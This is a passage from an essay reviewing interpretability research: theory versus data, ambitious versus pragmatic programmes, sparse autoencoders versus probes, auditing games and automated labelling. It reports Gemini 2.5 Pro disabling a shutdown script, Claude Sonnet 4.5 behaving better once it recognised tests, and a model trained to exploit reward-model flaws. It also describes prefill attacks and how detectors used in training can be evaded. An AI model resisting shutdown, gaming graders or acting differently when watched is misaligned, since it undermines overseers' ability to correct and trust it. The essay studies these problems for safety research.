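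A commenter on the review drew a different conclusion from the lack of applications. The commenter argued that deep learning theory is now fairly impressive, so its failure to connect with the best language models is evidence that the important complexity is in the data. In physics, almost anything can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks depends on the details of that piece. The commenter suspects that most successes of deep learning theory concern properties that don't depend on such details, and that explaining how models generalise requires a theory of data.

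The reviewer wasn't persuaded, because generalisation depends on the learner as well as the data. A rock learns nothing from any dataset. The reviewer thought the toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, had been more productive than all of deep learning theory because they led to methods that at least one leading AI company uses in its products. The reviewer also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists in either the data or the training process.

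Simon and colleagues think a complete theory needs both, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. The linear network supports this view. Its equation describes how quickly the network learns a mode of strength *s*, but *s* comes entirely from the data. A theorist can calculate *s* for a simple dataset, but nobody yet knows which statistics of ordinary text would play the same role for a language model.

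## Full understanding or particular uses

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Some want a complete account of its computation. Others prefer to pick a practical problem, such as detecting whether a model is lying, and use whatever method solves it. If simple tools are enough for the practical problems, a theory of features and circuits will need another justification.

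### The case for full understanding

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by the head of Anthropic (Amodei, 2025), is the best-known appeal for more interpretability research. Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI to check a treatment.

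Amodei's main reason for wanting interpretability is that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit. He compares asking a model whether it is deceitful to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. He also has more ordinary reasons. For example, lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

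This goal is less ambitious than a complete explanation, since a radiologist can find a tumour without a theory of how the brain thinks. But Amodei still wants to cover most of what a model contains, and he admits that Anthropic is far from that. It found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) sets a more demanding goal, to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models, compares current methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run gives the programmer a few facts, which together may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Exposing them would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is honest or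 that it is waiting for a chance to be dishonest. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from current ones. A safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if developers know why it works.

He proposes two ways to measure progress:

- For features, write down when a feature activates, predict its activations from that description alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.
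- For circuits, use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference doesn't matter. If an attention head only records whether a name is repeated, for example, its activations from any other sentence with a repeated name should do equally well.

Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging, because the field is not about to run out of tests. But if every method scores zero, researchers also can't use those tests to find out which method is closer to the truth.

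Gao's best evidence of progress is a comparison with the 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and leaves the ordinary neurons unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. However, Gao acknowledges that the older circuit is from GPT-2 small, which wasn't trained to be easy to interpret. He also says that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

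He thinks better measures could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 model with about 117 million parameters, from which researchers would then learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That goal is still a long way off. In January 2026, the forum post *AlgZoo* presented uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Gao could ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden mechanisms elsewhere in the network that might change it. If a well-supported answer is good enough, the commenter didn't see why anyone should call the programme ambitious. This is a good argument against certainty,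 but the two programmes still differ, because an explanation that passes strong tests should also help with questions nobody has asked yet, and a tool built for one task may not.

Another commenter gave a better reason to continue. If developers use a simple detector of bad behaviour to choose or train their models, they also reward models that evade the detector. A thorough understanding might be harder to evade, and might let developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

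### The case for particular uses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to share the ambitious goal, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why they gave it up. They now start from something that would help make very capable AI safe, such as detecting hidden goals in future systems. Then they look for a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that would be evidence of progress. For example, they could train a model to have a secret goal and see whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a test of what they have learned.

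Their own experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 on this research and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be, or whether a smaller error made an autoencoder more useful. The team also found that circuit methods work poorly on current models, which reason at length and act over many steps.

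Nanda's team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to work with the clear part and leave the rest unexplained. If they are right, a microscopic theory could correctly describe a network's main mechanisms but never account for the whole network.

They illustrate their approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on this model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this with a *steering vector*. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The difference roughly represents "this is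 a test", and subtracting it from the model's activations makes the model less likely to treat a prompt as a test. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubts this, but nobody can rule it out without knowing what the vector represents. Anthropic's workspace study of July 2026 made a similar change to the same model using vectors for individual words such as "fake", which at least gives a better idea of what the researchers removed.

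Another of the team's examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. Reading a model's reasoning also helps little if the model doesn't write down its real reasons, which is the kind of case Gao worries about.

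A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team thinks the objection might be right and disagrees internally about how much undirected research the field needs. But they expect undirected research to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

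Another commenter welcomed proxy tasks by quoting Kuhn on the acute problems that a new paradigm solves. But in Kuhn's cases the new framework provided the solution, as Franklin's theory did for the Leyden jar. A steering vector requires only that concepts correspond roughly to directions, so its success supports that assumption but gives almost no support to the rest of the theory of features and circuits.

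### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The clearest comparisons between microscopic methods and simpler ones concern linear probes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They expected sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses all the activations can learn accidental details of its training examples, while a few well-chosen autoencoder features might capture only the concept.

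They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Some requests only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous instruction and asked for synonyms of its key words. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

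The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had evidently lost information that the probe needed. They couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right features or whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent.

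The autoencoder also helped the linear probe. In an early version of the data, the best features for separating the two groups included one for question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too.

A single task could have been a bad choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They compared five standard ways to train a classifier on activations with a larger group that included those five plus probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder features. For each dataset, they chose the method from each group that did best on validation examples, then measured its score on separate test examples.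 They had earlier chosen methods by their test scores, which made the autoencoders look better than they were.

With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using few examples, unequal groups or wrong labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

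One apparent success came from letting the probe read every token of the text and not only the last. It mostly disappeared when the simpler methods could do the same:

| Autoencoder probe reads | Simpler probe reads | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | The last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever works better | Whichever works better | 8.7% |

The "living room" feature shows how a feature that looks good can fail. It scored 0.99 at detecting whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so a name such as "mentions of living rooms" was too broad.

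They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This supports Nanda's complaint that his team had learned little about an autoencoder's usefulness from better reconstruction.

A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* pointed out that even a perfect dictionary might do worse in this comparison. The main experiments used one layer for every task, and the relevant feature might be in another. A concept such as logical entailment might also be a combination of many features. A probe limited to a few features can't combine hundreds of weak clues the way a linear probe can.

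This ability is behind Olah's dog-head example, and it makes probes good detectors but poor evidence about a network's parts. The results therefore don't refute the theory of features, but they are seriously disappointing for anyone who expected it to produce better detectors. Probes are a boring technique that works, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

There are exceptions. Nanda's team cites a study in which sparse autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that critics overlook cases where interpretability led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to attention. This is a more direct success for circuits, because understanding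 a mechanism helped engineers design something new.

### Looking for an unknown problem

A researcher needs labelled examples to train a probe and has to know what to look for. A dictionary of features can be built without either, so it should be more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a blind *auditing game*. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model had learned about flaws in these graders, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and exploited them even when the result was worse for the user. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches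 of the training data.

Amodei fairly presents the game as practical experience of using interpretability to find flaws. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. But this doesn't show that they needed the weights. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so auditors who had that data could do about as well in this game without looking inside the model.

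Nanda's team considers the game valuable but is unsure whether this approach would work on a real hidden goal. A small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods were essentially elaborate searches for those documents. If a model developed a goal that no document described, searching the data would help much less, and internal methods might do better. The game can't settle this, because its designers had to plant the objective themselves.

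Outside methods have also done well at a related task, extracting a model's secret knowledge. A researcher can force the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Nanda's team reports that this simple trick, called a *prefill attack*, was the best available method.

Sparse autoencoders have been more successful at suggesting hypotheses. While studying why models make things up, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues found some features that were active only for people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active only for those it couldn't. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer instead of declining to give one, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The researchers hadn't searched for features that affect refusals, so this is good evidence that the model represents whether it can recall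 facts about something. A probe could probably have found the same distinction, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

### Whether there is enough time

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the power of AI. In 2025 he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected a true brain scan to take five to ten years, which means it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts are right, the scan could be at least three years too late. He hopes that export controls on chips will give democracies a lead of one or two years, and spending part of that lead on interpretability would help but wouldn't close the gap.

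Nanda's team wants research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five. This is a good reason to use simple tools now, but a less convincing reason for everyone to stop looking for a theory, since nobody knows when such AI will arrive and the tools may not work on later systems.

AI systems can also speed up the research. They already do much of the labelling of features, because there are too many for people to label by hand. At one minute per feature, the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person about 250 working years. In *automated interpretability*, a language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and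 the description gets a higher score the closer those predictions are.

The descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Smith and colleagues point out that a dictionary's average score can also mislead, because some features are active far more often than others. Suppose a dictionary has 99,000 clear features, each active on one token in 100,000, and 1,000 obscure features, each active on one token in ten. Then 99% of the features are clear, but a typical token activates about 100 obscure features and only about one that is clear. Smith's team recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

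Automation now goes beyond labelling. According to Nanda's team, one of the field's successes is making some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If agents keep improving, they may work out how networks compute before people do, so it is fair to ask why people should spend years on the problem.

But agents need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. Human researchers spent more than a year improving the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders, with little gain on the tasks that Kantamneni's team tested. Agents with the same measure of success would probably have improved the reconstructions faster, with just as little gain on those tasks. Gao's strictest tests would be a better target, but an agent can learn almost nothing from them if everything it tries scores zero.

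People would also have to decide whether to trust the explanation, especially if it came from a system that might have reasons to hide something. Some explanations are much easier to check than others. Olah, who wrote in 2023 that his research was meant to create a foundation for the field, wants to break large claims down into claims about small circuits, which people could check no matter who made them. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that simple experiments can test, and people could run those experiments even if they could never have discovered the theory themselves. People could check a catalogue of 30 million machine-written labels only by sampling it or using another machine.

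The prospect of automated research is therefore a good reason for people to leave the cataloguing to machines, but not to stop working on what counts as a correct explanation. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar case for the ambitious programme, arguing that AI might do much of the labour and that work people do now could prepare for it.
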